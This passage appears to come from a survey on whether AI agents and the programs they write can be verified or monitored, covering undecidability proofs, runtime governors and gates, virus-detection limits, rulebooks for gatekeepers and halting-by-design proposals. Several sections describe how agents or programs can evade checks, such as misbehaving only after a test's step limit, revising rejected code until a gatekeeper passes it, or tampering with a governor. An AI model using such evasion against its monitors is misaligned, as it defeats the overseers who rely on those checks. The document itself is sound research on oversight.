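The second step has a gap because the agent acts before the percept arrives. It therefore needs one action that is good for every possible percept, but viability guarantees only that each percept has some suitable action. For example, a rule might require a robot to call every coin toss correctly before the coin lands. Each outcome has a right call, so the rule is viable, but no policy has V. A verifier that always answers "no" is then correct, contrary to the theorem.

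Jilk's paper provides a way to repair this. It defines a rule as *consequence-independent* if the last percept makes no difference to whether a history is good, but the paper's theorem does not require this condition. If it did, an action that is good for one percept would be good for all of them. The rule should also be decidable, because Rice's theorem concerns computable functions, so some program must be able to find the good actions. If the rule is decidable, a program can find one by testing the actions in turn.

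The use of Rice's theorem is a more serious problem. Every policy is a computable partial function, but a question that is undecidable for all partial functions may be decidable for those that always return a value. The reduction produces an agent that runs p on x and, if that run ends, behaves perfectly from then on. The agent has V if p stops, and otherwise it never acts. The proof therefore shows that no verifier can always tell a good agent from one that never acts, a distinction that matters little for safety.

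For agents that always act, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the only rule is that the first action must not be *a*, and other actions are available. This rule is non-trivial, viable and consequence-independent, yet we can check any agent by computing its first action.

### The step-counting agent

The reduction for mail agents that answer every message also closes this gap for most rules of practical interest, with the cycle number replacing the message number. In cycle k the agent simulates p on x for k steps. If p has stopped by then and a bad action exists, the agent takes one. Otherwise it takes a good action. The agent therefore has V exactly when p never stops on x.

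If p stops after a million steps and the agent acts once a second, the agent will behave well for more than eleven days before its first bad action. An observer who watched it for a week would notice nothing wrong. Reading its code would reveal the danger at once, but a complete verifier can't reject every agent built this way, because those whose p never stops are good.

The reduction requires bad actions to remain available in arbitrarily late cycles. If only the first action can break the rule, then by the time the agent detects that p has stopped, it can no longer break the rule. A rule such as "never delete the archive" meets the condition because the agent could break it in any cycle. Jilk's conclusion therefore holds for agents that always act, provided the rule is decidable and consequence-independent, there are finitely many actions to test, and the agent never runs out of good actions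 or of later chances to take a bad one.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann model this kind of agent in more detail as a robot whose program runs an initial part and then repeats three parts forever. The *sense* part updates the robot's information about its surroundings, the *plan* part chooses from a fixed set of command blocks, and the *act* part carries out the result. An observer can read the program and watch the robot, and wants to know whether the robot's actions will always have some property, such as being legal.

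Their definition of a non-trivial property includes the condition that Jilk's lacks. Some program must always satisfy the property, and it must be possible to replace that program's actions at the start of a later cycle so that it keeps running but eventually violates the property. A rule about only the first action does not qualify.

In their proof, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann add a Turing machine's computation to a well-behaved program. The robot advances this computation by 100 steps in each cycle and switches to the other set of actions if the machine stops. No algorithm can therefore tell, for every robot, whether its actions will always satisfy the property. The argument requires unlimited memory because the stored computation may grow without limit, and they concede that this assumption is too strong in practice.

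### A robot that consults its verifier

Their main theorem allows robots to have bounded memory, but it concerns a narrower question. One robot "targets" another by sending it a message meant to influence what it does, and the observer wants to know whether the message is acceptable. For instance, robot A may advise robot B on whether to steer a runaway trolley left or right, and the observer may consider "go left" acceptable advice but not "go right".

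The model includes a list of *exceptional situations* like this one. When B is in such a situation, A's message may depend only on B's program, B's internal state and the situation, not on A's own state. The observer uses a module that receives this information together with A's program, and answers "yes" if A's message will be acceptable and "no" otherwise. The module may be an algorithm or an oracle, a black box that returns answers by unknown means, but it must always answer within a robot's time and memory limits.

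The property counts as non-trivial if, in at least one exceptional situation, one message satisfies it and another does not, whichever robots are involved. The theorem then states that no module is right about every robot. To prove it, the authors write a program for A that does two things when it targets a robot B in that situation, provided that B's program is no longer than its own:

1. It calls the module to find out whether a robot with B's program, targeting this same B, would send an acceptable message.
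2. If the answer is "yes", it sends the unacceptable message. If the answer is "no", it sends the acceptable one.

If A targets a second robot that has the same program, the call is about what A itself will send. A then sends the opposite of the answer, so either answer is wrong. This is the diagonal argument for the halting problem in a new setting, and it does not depend on the undecidability of halting.

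The proof depends mostly on the assumption that robots can call the module. A programmer can copy an algorithm into a robot's program if it fits, but somebody has to connect the robots to an oracle. The theorem does not rule out a perfect oracle that the observer can use but no robot can call, so the paper's phrase "algorithmic or otherwise" is broader than the proof supports.

The theorem also depends on the limit on the module's resources, because the question concerns one message rather than an endless future. Suppose that every robot computes its message within a minute. An observer with an equally fast computer can run the robot's program on the same data for a minute and read the message. To do the opposite of this prediction, a robot would have to simulate itself in full and then compute its reply within the same minute, which it can't do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an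 observer with somewhat more computing power than the robots.

The proof also assumes that adding the two steps to a valid robot program always yields another valid program, and that some robot runs it. A manufacturer could break this assumption by refusing programs that call the verifier. The restriction on exceptional situations is needed because A's call does not specify the internal state of the robot in question. If messages could depend on that state, the verifier might need that information to answer. Finally, the proof assumes that the verifier never answers "I don't know". A verifier that gave this answer for robots that consult it could still be right about all the others.

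Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor", their term for a module that predicts whether a given robot's interactions will be ethical. Their argument does not apply to a device between the robot and its transmitter that receives the finished message. Such a device only has to classify "go right" as unacceptable and block it. By then the robot has already chosen its message, so it can no longer do the opposite of what the classification says it will do.

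### Checking each action instead

Jilk proposes such a device and calls it a "deontological governor". It receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and passes the action on only if the resulting history is good. Otherwise it substitutes a good action, which in the worst case requires testing every action in Y. Mechanisms that watch an agent as it acts and block or replace forbidden actions are generally called *runtime monitors*.

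The governor's task is much easier than a verifier's because it only has to decide whether one finite history is good, while a verifier has to decide this for infinitely many histories at once. For the governor to work, G must be decidable and viable. G should also be consequence-independent, because the governor has to judge an action before the next percept arrives.

If p stops after a million steps, the step-counting agent proposes to delete the archive in cycle 1,000,000, and the governor substitutes a harmless reply, as it does in every later cycle. If p never stops, the governor never has to intervene. The agent and governor together have property V in both cases, so nobody needs to know whether p stops.

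Jilk also sees practical advantages in using a governor. Developers who proved by hand that a particular agent is good would need a new proof whenever they changed the code, and the proof would have to cover everything the agent might learn. The governor stays the same when the agent changes, so developers need to verify it only once. But a new sensor or actuator would require a new version of the governor's rule, and the rule must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. Jilk argues separately that no rule about actions can guarantee good outcomes in the physical world.

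### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A governor can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done on other inputs. Schneider derives three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

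- It judges each run of the program on its own. A ban on leaking information fails this test, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which require that something never happens. The forbidden event need not be dangerous. A finite record can show that an agent has broken such a rule, but not that the agent will always follow it. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens. No finite record can show that an agent has broken it, because the event may still happen later, so the monitor never has grounds to step in.

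One of Schneider's enforceable rules is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee that the program will provide it, because the program may stop.

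Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose a rule says that no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared resource. A finite record can show a violation, but the monitor can't prevent one by terminating the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit. Users may then wait forever, even though the program hasn't broken the rule.

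Schneider's result also assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor and that every relevant action reaches it. To enforce the rule about messages, someone has to identify every way the program can send one, including ways hidden deep inside the system.

### Enforcing what no algorithm can decide

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, connected this theory to undecidability. They compare monitors with two other mechanisms. *Static analysis* accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and always finishes. *Program rewriting* edits a program before it runs so that it can't break the rule, while programs that already obey the rule must keep behaving equivalently. Their examples show how the three differ:

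| Rule for the program | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector of a disk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Stops on at least one input | No | No | No |

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A rule against writing to the boot sector, which holds the code that starts a computer, is not one of them, because deciding for every program whether it will ever write there would solve the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce this rule by intervening when a program is about to write there, without determining whether the original program was safe.

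Rewriting can avoid an even harder question, which is whether a program's behavior depends on the existence of a secret file. A rewriter changes the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. The program can then no longer react to the file, and if it would have ignored the file anyway, it behaves as before. No monitor can enforce the rule that behavior must not depend on the file, because the rule compares what the program does with what it would have done if the file had not been there.

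If a monitor can enforce a rule, the set of programs that break the rule is confirmable, since one can search the finite records of all a program's possible runs until a violation turns up. Hamlen and colleagues show that this condition is not sufficient for enforcement, although earlier work had treated it as such. For example, a monitor that can intervene only by terminating programs can't enforce the rule that a program must never terminate.

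A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose programs announce when they have finished with a shared resource, a service then gives it to another program, and the rule forbids false announcements. A monitor can recognise a false announcement when the program uses the resource again, but by then another program may be using it. To block the announcement itself, the monitor would have to predict everything the program might do afterwards, which is undecidable. The same problem arises with a rule that an AI assistant must not report a job as finished if it will later alter the result. Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose a narrower class, the rules that meet the earlier condition and that rewriting can also enforce.

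Even where a monitor works, certification in advance may be preferable. Static analysis finds a problem before the program runs, whereas a monitor may intervene halfway through a task, leaving work that somebody may have to undo. Monitors also usually slow a program down.

### Two rules for a payment assistant

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents that send emails, transfer money and use other software. Many of their actions are irreversible. Ray's monitor, called a gate, receives the record of actions already carried out and the agent's next proposed action, which it allows, blocks or replaces. The agent continues in each case.

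Ray requires two things of a gate, which correspond to soundness and completeness in a verifier. The record must never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and the gate must let all the agent's proposals through unchanged if they obey the rule. If at least one endless sequence of actions obeys the rule, a computable gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite record still complies.

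If the rule meets these conditions, the gate adds the proposed action to the record and runs the algorithm. Conversely, if a gate enforced a rule that was not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions would break the rule even though the agent could still go on to comply after any finite part of it. The gate decides from only the past and the current proposal, so it would have to allow each action in case the agent went on to comply, and would let the whole forbidden sequence through. The rule must therefore be a safety property. The gate also supplies the algorithm for checking finite records, since a record complies exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

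One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day. Suppose the limit is 500 euros and the assistant has already sent Anna 300 today. It proposes another 150, and the gate allows this because the total would be 450. It then proposes 100, which the gate blocks because the total would be 550. The gate allows a further 50, which brings the total to exactly 500. The gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day, and a trustworthy clock. If the assistant is a step-counting agent that tries to overspend once p has stopped, no general verifier could certify it in advance, but the gate still enforces the limit.

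Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that the assistant must eventually send a confirmation after every payment. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once whether to allow it. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that would have sent the confirmation next. If it allows the payment, the assistant may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't take the money back.

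A monitor that can delay actions can avoid this problem by holding the payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the payment can wait and the assistant can confirm it before it goes through.

Another solution is to require the confirmation within ten actions of the payment. This deadline is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. If the assistant has taken nine other actions since the payment, the gate blocks everything except the confirmation. But if the assistant never proposes the confirmation, it remains stuck without having broken the rule. A gate that can replace actions could send the confirmation itself when the assistant next proposes something else.

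A third kind of rule can be enforced only if somebody can supply the judgements it depends on. Ray's example is that the assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. This is a safety property, but to enforce it the gate must be able to recognise personal data. Ray's theorem takes such judgements as given, so its guarantee is only as reliable as they are.

A language model used as the judge can miss few violations only by (in some cases) blocking many acceptable actions. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 of them goals that an attacker might plant. When the target was to miss at most 10 per cent of the planted goals, Gemma-2-9B blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The threshold had to be cautious because it was set using few planted goals, so a larger sample might reduce the share of ordinary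 tasks blocked.

### When the rule itself is undecidable

Undecidability can also affect the rules that a gate enforces. Someone who writes a long set of rules may want to know whether they forbid anything at all. Ray shows that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero. Two such counters can imitate any Turing machine, so the question is as hard as the halting problem. The gate can still check each action against the rules, but the person who wrote them may not know whether it will ever block anything.

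The question becomes decidable under restrictions that many practical rules satisfy. Roughly, the counters may only go up, and the rules may compare them only with fixed numbers. The daily transfer limit is such a rule. Once a total passes the limit, its exact value no longer matters, and one recipient over the limit is enough for a violation. An analysis therefore needs to follow only one recipient and a limited range of totals. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules.

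For other rules, even a single action can be impossible to judge. "Never send anyone a program that would delete their archive" is a safety property, because each violation consists of one forbidden message. But to enforce it, the gate would have to decide what an arbitrary program will do. Ray's result implies that no gate can enforce this rule without also blocking some acceptable messages. A gate could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as letting the agent send only programs from an approved list. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may prohibit conduct that the original allows.

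## A gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI

Language-model agents often carry out a task by writing a short program and submitting it for execution. A gatekeeper then has to decide from the code alone whether the program may run. Makers of antivirus software have faced much the same problem since the 1980s, and a proof that nobody can solve it perfectly followed soon after.

### Cohen's proof about viruses

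The computer scientist Leonard Adleman recalls in *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) that Fred Cohen, a student in a computer security class, proposed a new kind of threat. Cohen's virus is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it is a virus. Suppose D were such an algorithm. We could write a program that runs D on the program's own text. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, and if D answers "not a virus", it infects another program, so D is wrong in both cases. The robot that consults its verifier does the same thing, but because D is an algorithm, a virus writer can copy it into the program and doesn't need access to an oracle.

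A gatekeeper could instead watch what programs do, but Cohen objects that infection can look like legitimate work. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by this definition. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would have to judge the input from its text, which is again undecidable. This objection is weaker than the proof about texts, because a monitor can block every attempt to modify another program without judging any text, although it would also block the compiler.

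Any particular virus has a detector. Cohen's example is a virus whose first line is 1234567. A modified run command can refuse to run any program with that first line, but the attacker can then evade the check by changing the line to 123456. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's theorem with a later result that undetectable viruses exist. "Virus" here means the endless family of versions that a self-altering program can produce, so each individual version still has a detector. For every detector, one can write a program of this kind that contains the detector and infects only if the detector clears it. If the detector clears the program, it misses a virus, and if it flags the program, it raises a false alarm.

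Cohen (1984) concluded that a system has some potential for protection only if it limits sharing, forbids sharing, or gives up general-purpose computation, and that only limited sharing seemed practical. People nevertheless kept sharing software and running it on general-purpose machines, and they accepted that their defenses would make errors. Cohen had also suggested that a defender might accept some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. Antivirus companies keep lists of known viruses and update them as reports arrive, and virus writers respond with "polymorphic" viruses that change themselves so that they no longer match the current list.

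The list of undecidable problems has also grown. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger, as a step-counting agent's behaviour does. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem and aiming for methods that work well in practice.

Antivirus software usually lets a program run unless it finds a reason to block it, because people want to run whatever they like. A gatekeeper for an AI's programs can instead admit only programs it can certify as safe, but it will then refuse some safe ones.

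### Three norms and two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle asks whether such a gatekeeper could ever have a complete set of rules. In the model, an AI submits programs in a universal language, with no limit on time or memory. The gatekeeper may read each program and simulate it for as long as it likes. A program can do three visible things: perform a forbidden operation (opening a safe), publish a value, or return an answer and stop. Three separate norms each divide all programs into permitted and forbidden ones:

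- *Safety:* when the program runs on input 0, it never opens the safe.
- *Confidentiality:* the input is a secret, either 0 or 1, and the program publishes the same sequence of values in both cases.
- *Response:* the program eventually returns an answer on every input. The norm sets no deadline and ignores the quality of the answer.

In the case of confidentiality, the observer sees the published values and their order but has no clock, so can't tell a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow.

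The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. A rulebook covers a program if a fixed checking procedure accepts some certificate for that program, such as the number of steps it takes to open the safe.

A rulebook is *exact* if it covers every program on its side of the norm and no others. The sets that certificates can cover are exactly the confirmable sets, so one side of a norm has an exact rulebook only if that side is confirmable.

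### Which verdicts evidence can support

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 states that unsafe programs are confirmable and safe ones are not, and that for confidentiality and response neither side is confirmable.

The argument about safety is the same as for mail agents. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe. But a program can also run p on x internally and open the safe only after p halts. Such a program is safe exactly when p never halts on x. A procedure that could confirm the safety of every safe program could therefore also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

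The proofs for the other norms use the same method with different programs:

| Norm | Program that complies exactly when p never stops on x | Program that violates the norm exactly when p never stops on x |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Run p on x, then open the safe | No general construction, because violations are confirmable |
| Confidentiality | Run p on x, then publish the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run p on x, then publish 0 |
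| Response | On input n, run p on x for n steps. Loop for ever if p has stopped, otherwise answer | Run p on x, then answer |

The table's example shows why nobody can confirm a leak. The program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, and otherwise runs p on x before publishing 0. The two published sequences differ only if the second run never publishes anything, and no finite observation can establish that.

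This depends on observers having no clock. If they could time each publication, any difference between the two runs would appear at a definite step, and a rulebook could cover every leak. But the norm would then also forbid programs that merely take longer with one secret than the other.

Safety is also the easiest of the three norms in that a device that solved the halting problem could decide it for every program, which Pérez-Acle proves is not true of confidentiality or response. Checking whether a program ever opens the safe takes the answer to only one halting question, while checking whether it answers every input takes the answers to infinitely many.

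### What a finite record can settle

Theorem 2 covers every norm that judges programs only by their visible behaviour. A *finite record* lists, for finitely many inputs, the first few visible things a program does on each. A program fits the record if its behaviour on those inputs begins that way, whatever it does later or on other inputs. Under the theorem, a category of programs is confirmable exactly when some algorithm can list a set of finite records such that the programs in the category are exactly those that fit at least one record.

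If there is such a list, we can confirm membership by running a program on the inputs in each record until its behaviour fits one. The proof of the converse attaches a hidden run of p on x to a member of the category, which we can call A:

1. Suppose that some program B visibly does everything A does and more, but is not in the category. Write a program that behaves like A while it secretly runs p on x, and continues like B if the secret run ends. This program is in the category exactly when p never stops on x, so the category is not confirmable.
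2. Suppose instead that no program that does just a finite part of what A does is in the category. Write a program that, on input n, first secretly runs p on x for n steps and stays silent if p has stopped. Otherwise it behaves like A while the secret run continues, and falls silent if that run ends. If p stops, the program does only a finite part of what A does, so again it is in the category exactly when p never stops on x.

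A program in a confirmable category therefore stays in it if more behaviour is added, and a finite part of the program's behaviour is enough to put it there. We can produce the list by writing, for each finite record, a program that does only what the record contains, and keeping the record if the procedure confirms that program.

A silent program runs forever without doing anything visible. Every other program does at least as much, so by the theorem, a confirmable category that contains the silent program must contain all programs. If a norm permits some programs and forbids others, the side that contains the silent program is therefore never confirmable. The silent program complies with safety and confidentiality because it never opens the safe and leaks nothing, so no rulebook covers exactly the programs that comply with safety, or exactly those that comply with confidentiality. It violates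 the response norm because it never answers, so no rulebook covers exactly the programs that violate that norm.

A gatekeeper can therefore certify every compliant program only if the requirement describes something that the program visibly does on finitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle's examples include publishing a signed attestation before acting and calling an audit function on input 0.

Suppose a program will run once, on a fixed input, and may write to a database. The rule "it never writes to the database without a log entry" permits the silent program, so the gatekeeper cannot in general confirm compliance. If the rule is instead "its first visible action is to write a log entry", the silent program violates it, and the gatekeeper can certify a compliant program by simulating it until the entry appears, since nothing the program does later can undo that.

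However, the second rule is much weaker. A program that writes a log entry and then deletes the whole database complies with it. If the rule were extended to every input, compliance would again be impossible to confirm, because no finite record covers infinitely many inputs. If the rule must say "never", Pérez-Acle's alternatives are to accept a list that omits some compliant programs, or to enforce the rule while the program runs.

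### A safe program that the rulebook omits

Any sound rulebook for permitting safe programs omits infinitely many of them, because otherwise a finite list of additions would make it exact.

Pérez-Acle explicitly constructs one of the omitted programs. The program uses its own text, which a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows is possible in any standard universal language. It tries every possible certificate in turn and opens the safe if the rulebook accepts one as evidence that this same program is safe.

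If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it. The search then never succeeds and the safe stays closed, so the program is safe even though the rulebook does not certify it.

The program consists of the rulebook's checking procedure plus a fixed amount of extra code. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four sound checkers, one of which certifies any program whose text contains no forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added 938 to 949 characters.

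Any answer D gives about Cohen's virus is wrong. The rulebook can avoid error by giving no answer, which leaves it sound but incomplete. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound also knows that the omitted program is safe, and could add a rule that permits it. The longer rulebook would omit another program, built from the longer rulebook's checking procedure.

For practical purposes this gap may not matter, since nobody needs a program whose only task is to look for its own certificate. (A variant of the program matters more when programs have a time limit, because it forces any checker that is always right to spend almost the whole limit on it.)

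### Programs that depend on open mathematics

A sound rulebook may also have to omit programs that nobody designed to defeat it, such as the program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle tested that program for up to a million steps, and it passed every time. A comparison program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

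Programs whose halting depends on an unsolved conjecture can be very short. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. A similar machine with 744 states exists for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Before November 2026, no gatekeeper could have certified that either machine runs for ever. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof has about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and several people compiled it independently on the day Alpöge announced it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*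 (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. A rulebook that accepts Lean proofs could now cover the 744-state machine if someone also proves that the machine encodes the hypothesis correctly.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the proof as enormous and available only in Lean, and expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. A gatekeeper doesn't need to understand the proof, but it must check that the proof establishes the intended statement. A Lean file can make a hard claim trivial by redefining a symbol, so the people checking Alpöge's proof also ran a tool that looks for such redefinitions.

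Goldbach's conjecture is still unproved, but 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker claim, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Lean has checked this proof too. A gatekeeper could therefore certify a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker claim, but not the original program, even though the two might differ by only one line.

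### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still closed.

Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and at 128 steps or more it missed none.

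The confidentiality test compared what a program had published by the cut-off when run with each of the two secrets. From 64 steps upwards it wrongly forbade 0.03 to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on their length, and running it for longer did not help. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every wrongly forbidden program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead at the cut-off. The test could avoid these errors by comparing only as many values as both runs had published, but it would then permit a program that leaks the secret by ceasing to publish.

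The figures leave out programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify as safe or unsafe. A program could be classified only if it stopped, repeated itself, or met some other decisive condition. A program like the one for Goldbach's conjecture would have been excluded, so the result of no misses at 128 steps applies only to programs that were fairly easy to classify.

The choice of language also affects such figures. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study a common type of Turing machine whose tape has a left end. They prove that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for a proportion of these machines that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The algorithm succeeds because almost every random machine soon runs off the left end, so the argument doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions.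 Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, likewise warn that in some universal languages most programs may stop or hang for trivial reasons.

An exhaustive study of very small machines gives a more reliable picture. Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts, which was enough to cover all machines of that size. General methods decided all but 13. Most of these methods look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and cannot be left once the machine is in it. Such a set is a certificate that the machine never halts. The remaining 13 machines needed individual proofs, and one of them enters its endless loop only after more than 10^51 steps. The behaviour of some six-state machines is an open problem that the authors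 expect to be hard.

Tests on random programs can therefore show that difficult cases are rare in a particular population, but not how often an adversary will produce one. An adversary can defeat a test of 128 steps by writing a program that counts down from 63 and then opens the safe, which happens at step 129 on Pérez-Acle's machine. The adversary only has to change the starting number to defeat a longer test. Reading the code would expose this program, but the adversary can replace the countdown with a computation whose length is much harder to predict.

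An AI that writes programs may fall anywhere between these two cases. If it revises each rejected program until the gatekeeper accepts it, it could produce late violations more often than chance would, even without intending to deceive. The test catches early violations, so the unsafe programs that remain are those that misbehave late. To estimate the error rate, one would need to sample programs that the AI wrote while working with that gatekeeper.

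### When the theorems apply

Pérez-Acle proposes three questions for deciding whether Theorems 1 and 2 apply to a given system:

1. Is the submitted code written in a universal language, and may it run for any length of time?
2. Is the norm about the program's visible behaviour and not about its text?
3. Must every rule rest on evidence that a machine can check?

The theorems apply if all three answers are yes. Suppose an AI office assistant writes Python scripts, no script is ever allowed to delete the archive, and the gatekeeper admits a script only if it has a proof that a computer can check. All three answers are yes here, so there are safe scripts the gatekeeper will never admit.

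If the office stops every script after ten seconds, the gatekeeper can settle the question about running time by running each script in isolation for that long. If the rule is that no script may contain a call to the delete function, the gatekeeper only has to search the text, though a script might still destroy the archive by overwriting it. If the office accepts a manager's judgement in place of a proof, the theorems no longer apply, but no machine can check whether the manager is right.

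The question about language covers every program the gatekeeper must judge, including those the assistant would rarely write. Most office scripts don't need unlimited loops. If the office accepts only scripts in a language without such loops, the answer becomes no, and the assistant has to rewrite any script the gatekeeper rejects.

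## Agents built to stop: what limits on time, memory and input change

A script in a language without unlimited loops always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building whole AI systems with this property. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that the question becomes decidable if the AI's design ensures that it halts. The question is decidable for some halting systems, but only because they have other limits as well, and answering it may still take too long to be practical.

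### The judge and the filter

Melo and colleagues treat an AI model as a program M that takes an input i and returns an output M(i). A *judge function* J(i, o) returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i, and "false" otherwise. J must reject at least one pair and accept at least one output for every input. The model is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every i. The authors take the judge as given, though they consider defining it the main practical difficulty.

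Their first example is a feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic and therefore always halts. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a verifier can run the network on every one and pass each result to the judge. This check always finishes and always gives the right verdict.

For L = 20 there are about a million inputs, which are easy to check. For L = 300, enough for 37 characters of plain text, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable, and they suggest a filter instead. The judge examines each output as the model produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. For example, if a model returns 1.3 as the probability that a picture shows a cat, the filter can change this to 1.

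The filtered system is aligned whatever the model does, but it must run the judge every time and sometimes returns a useless substitute. It is essentially Jilk's governor for an agent that answers once. Inputs can be long, because the filter judges only those that arrive. The filter needs an output to judge, so Melo and colleagues restrict it to models that halt. A timer would remove this restriction by returning the substitute whenever the model takes more than, say, a minute.

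Halting alone is no evidence of good behaviour. Melo and colleagues point out that one can make any halting program misaligned by changing its outputs.

### Loops and counters

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers limit the number of tokens to ensure that every answer ends. But an agent is usually a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results of the agent's actions back to the model. Melo and colleagues warn that putting a halting model in such a loop may produce an agent that never halts.

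They also note that the judge assesses only individual outputs of the model. This matters even if the loop ends. A judge might approve each of a thousand polite emails, although sending them all to the same person would be harassment.

Their remedy is either a global counter that ends the whole run after a fixed number of steps, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave. The final state may be a short loop, such as printing "Wait" forever. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one.

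They also propose giving the agent a reason to stop. Its utility would be U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. For instance, if no reward is above 100 and the penalty is e^(0.1t), the penalty outweighs any reward from step 47 onwards.

Melo and colleagues say that this mathematically guarantees halting, but the guarantee holds only if the agent maximises U accurately, can stop, and no longer incurs the cost once it has stopped. A trained agent may maximise U only roughly. Using a counter outside the agent to stop it requires none of these assumptions.

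The counter must also cover restarts. If an office restarts its assistant every morning and lets it read the previous day's notes, the daily runs together form a loop with no limit, even though each run ends.

### Which limits make safety decidable

Melo and colleagues conclude that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. This doesn't follow if inputs can be arbitrarily long. When the step-counting agent receives message n, it simulates program p on input x for n steps. It answers every message, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever misbehave. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to show that assuming termination does not remove undecidability. Checking all 2^L inputs works because the input length L is fixed, a condition that Melo and colleagues omit from their general claim.

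A time limit that grows with the message's length isn't enough either. If message n is n characters long, a step-counting agent can finish in a time that grows only moderately with n.

A fixed limit of T steps is enough, even for messages of any length. An agent that stops after T steps can read at most T characters, so a verifier needs to try only finitely many beginnings of messages. (This applies to rules about the output alone. If the rule compares the output with the whole message, the unread part may matter too.)

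Limiting memory can also make verification decidable for an agent that never halts. For example, a lift controller may run forever, but if it has only m bits of memory, including anything it can write down and read again later, it has at most 2^m states. A verifier can start from the initial state, add every state the controller can reach in one step on any input, and repeat this until no new states appear. If none of the actions found along the way is forbidden, the controller will never take a forbidden action.

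These are the cases for the rule that an agent must never delete the archive:

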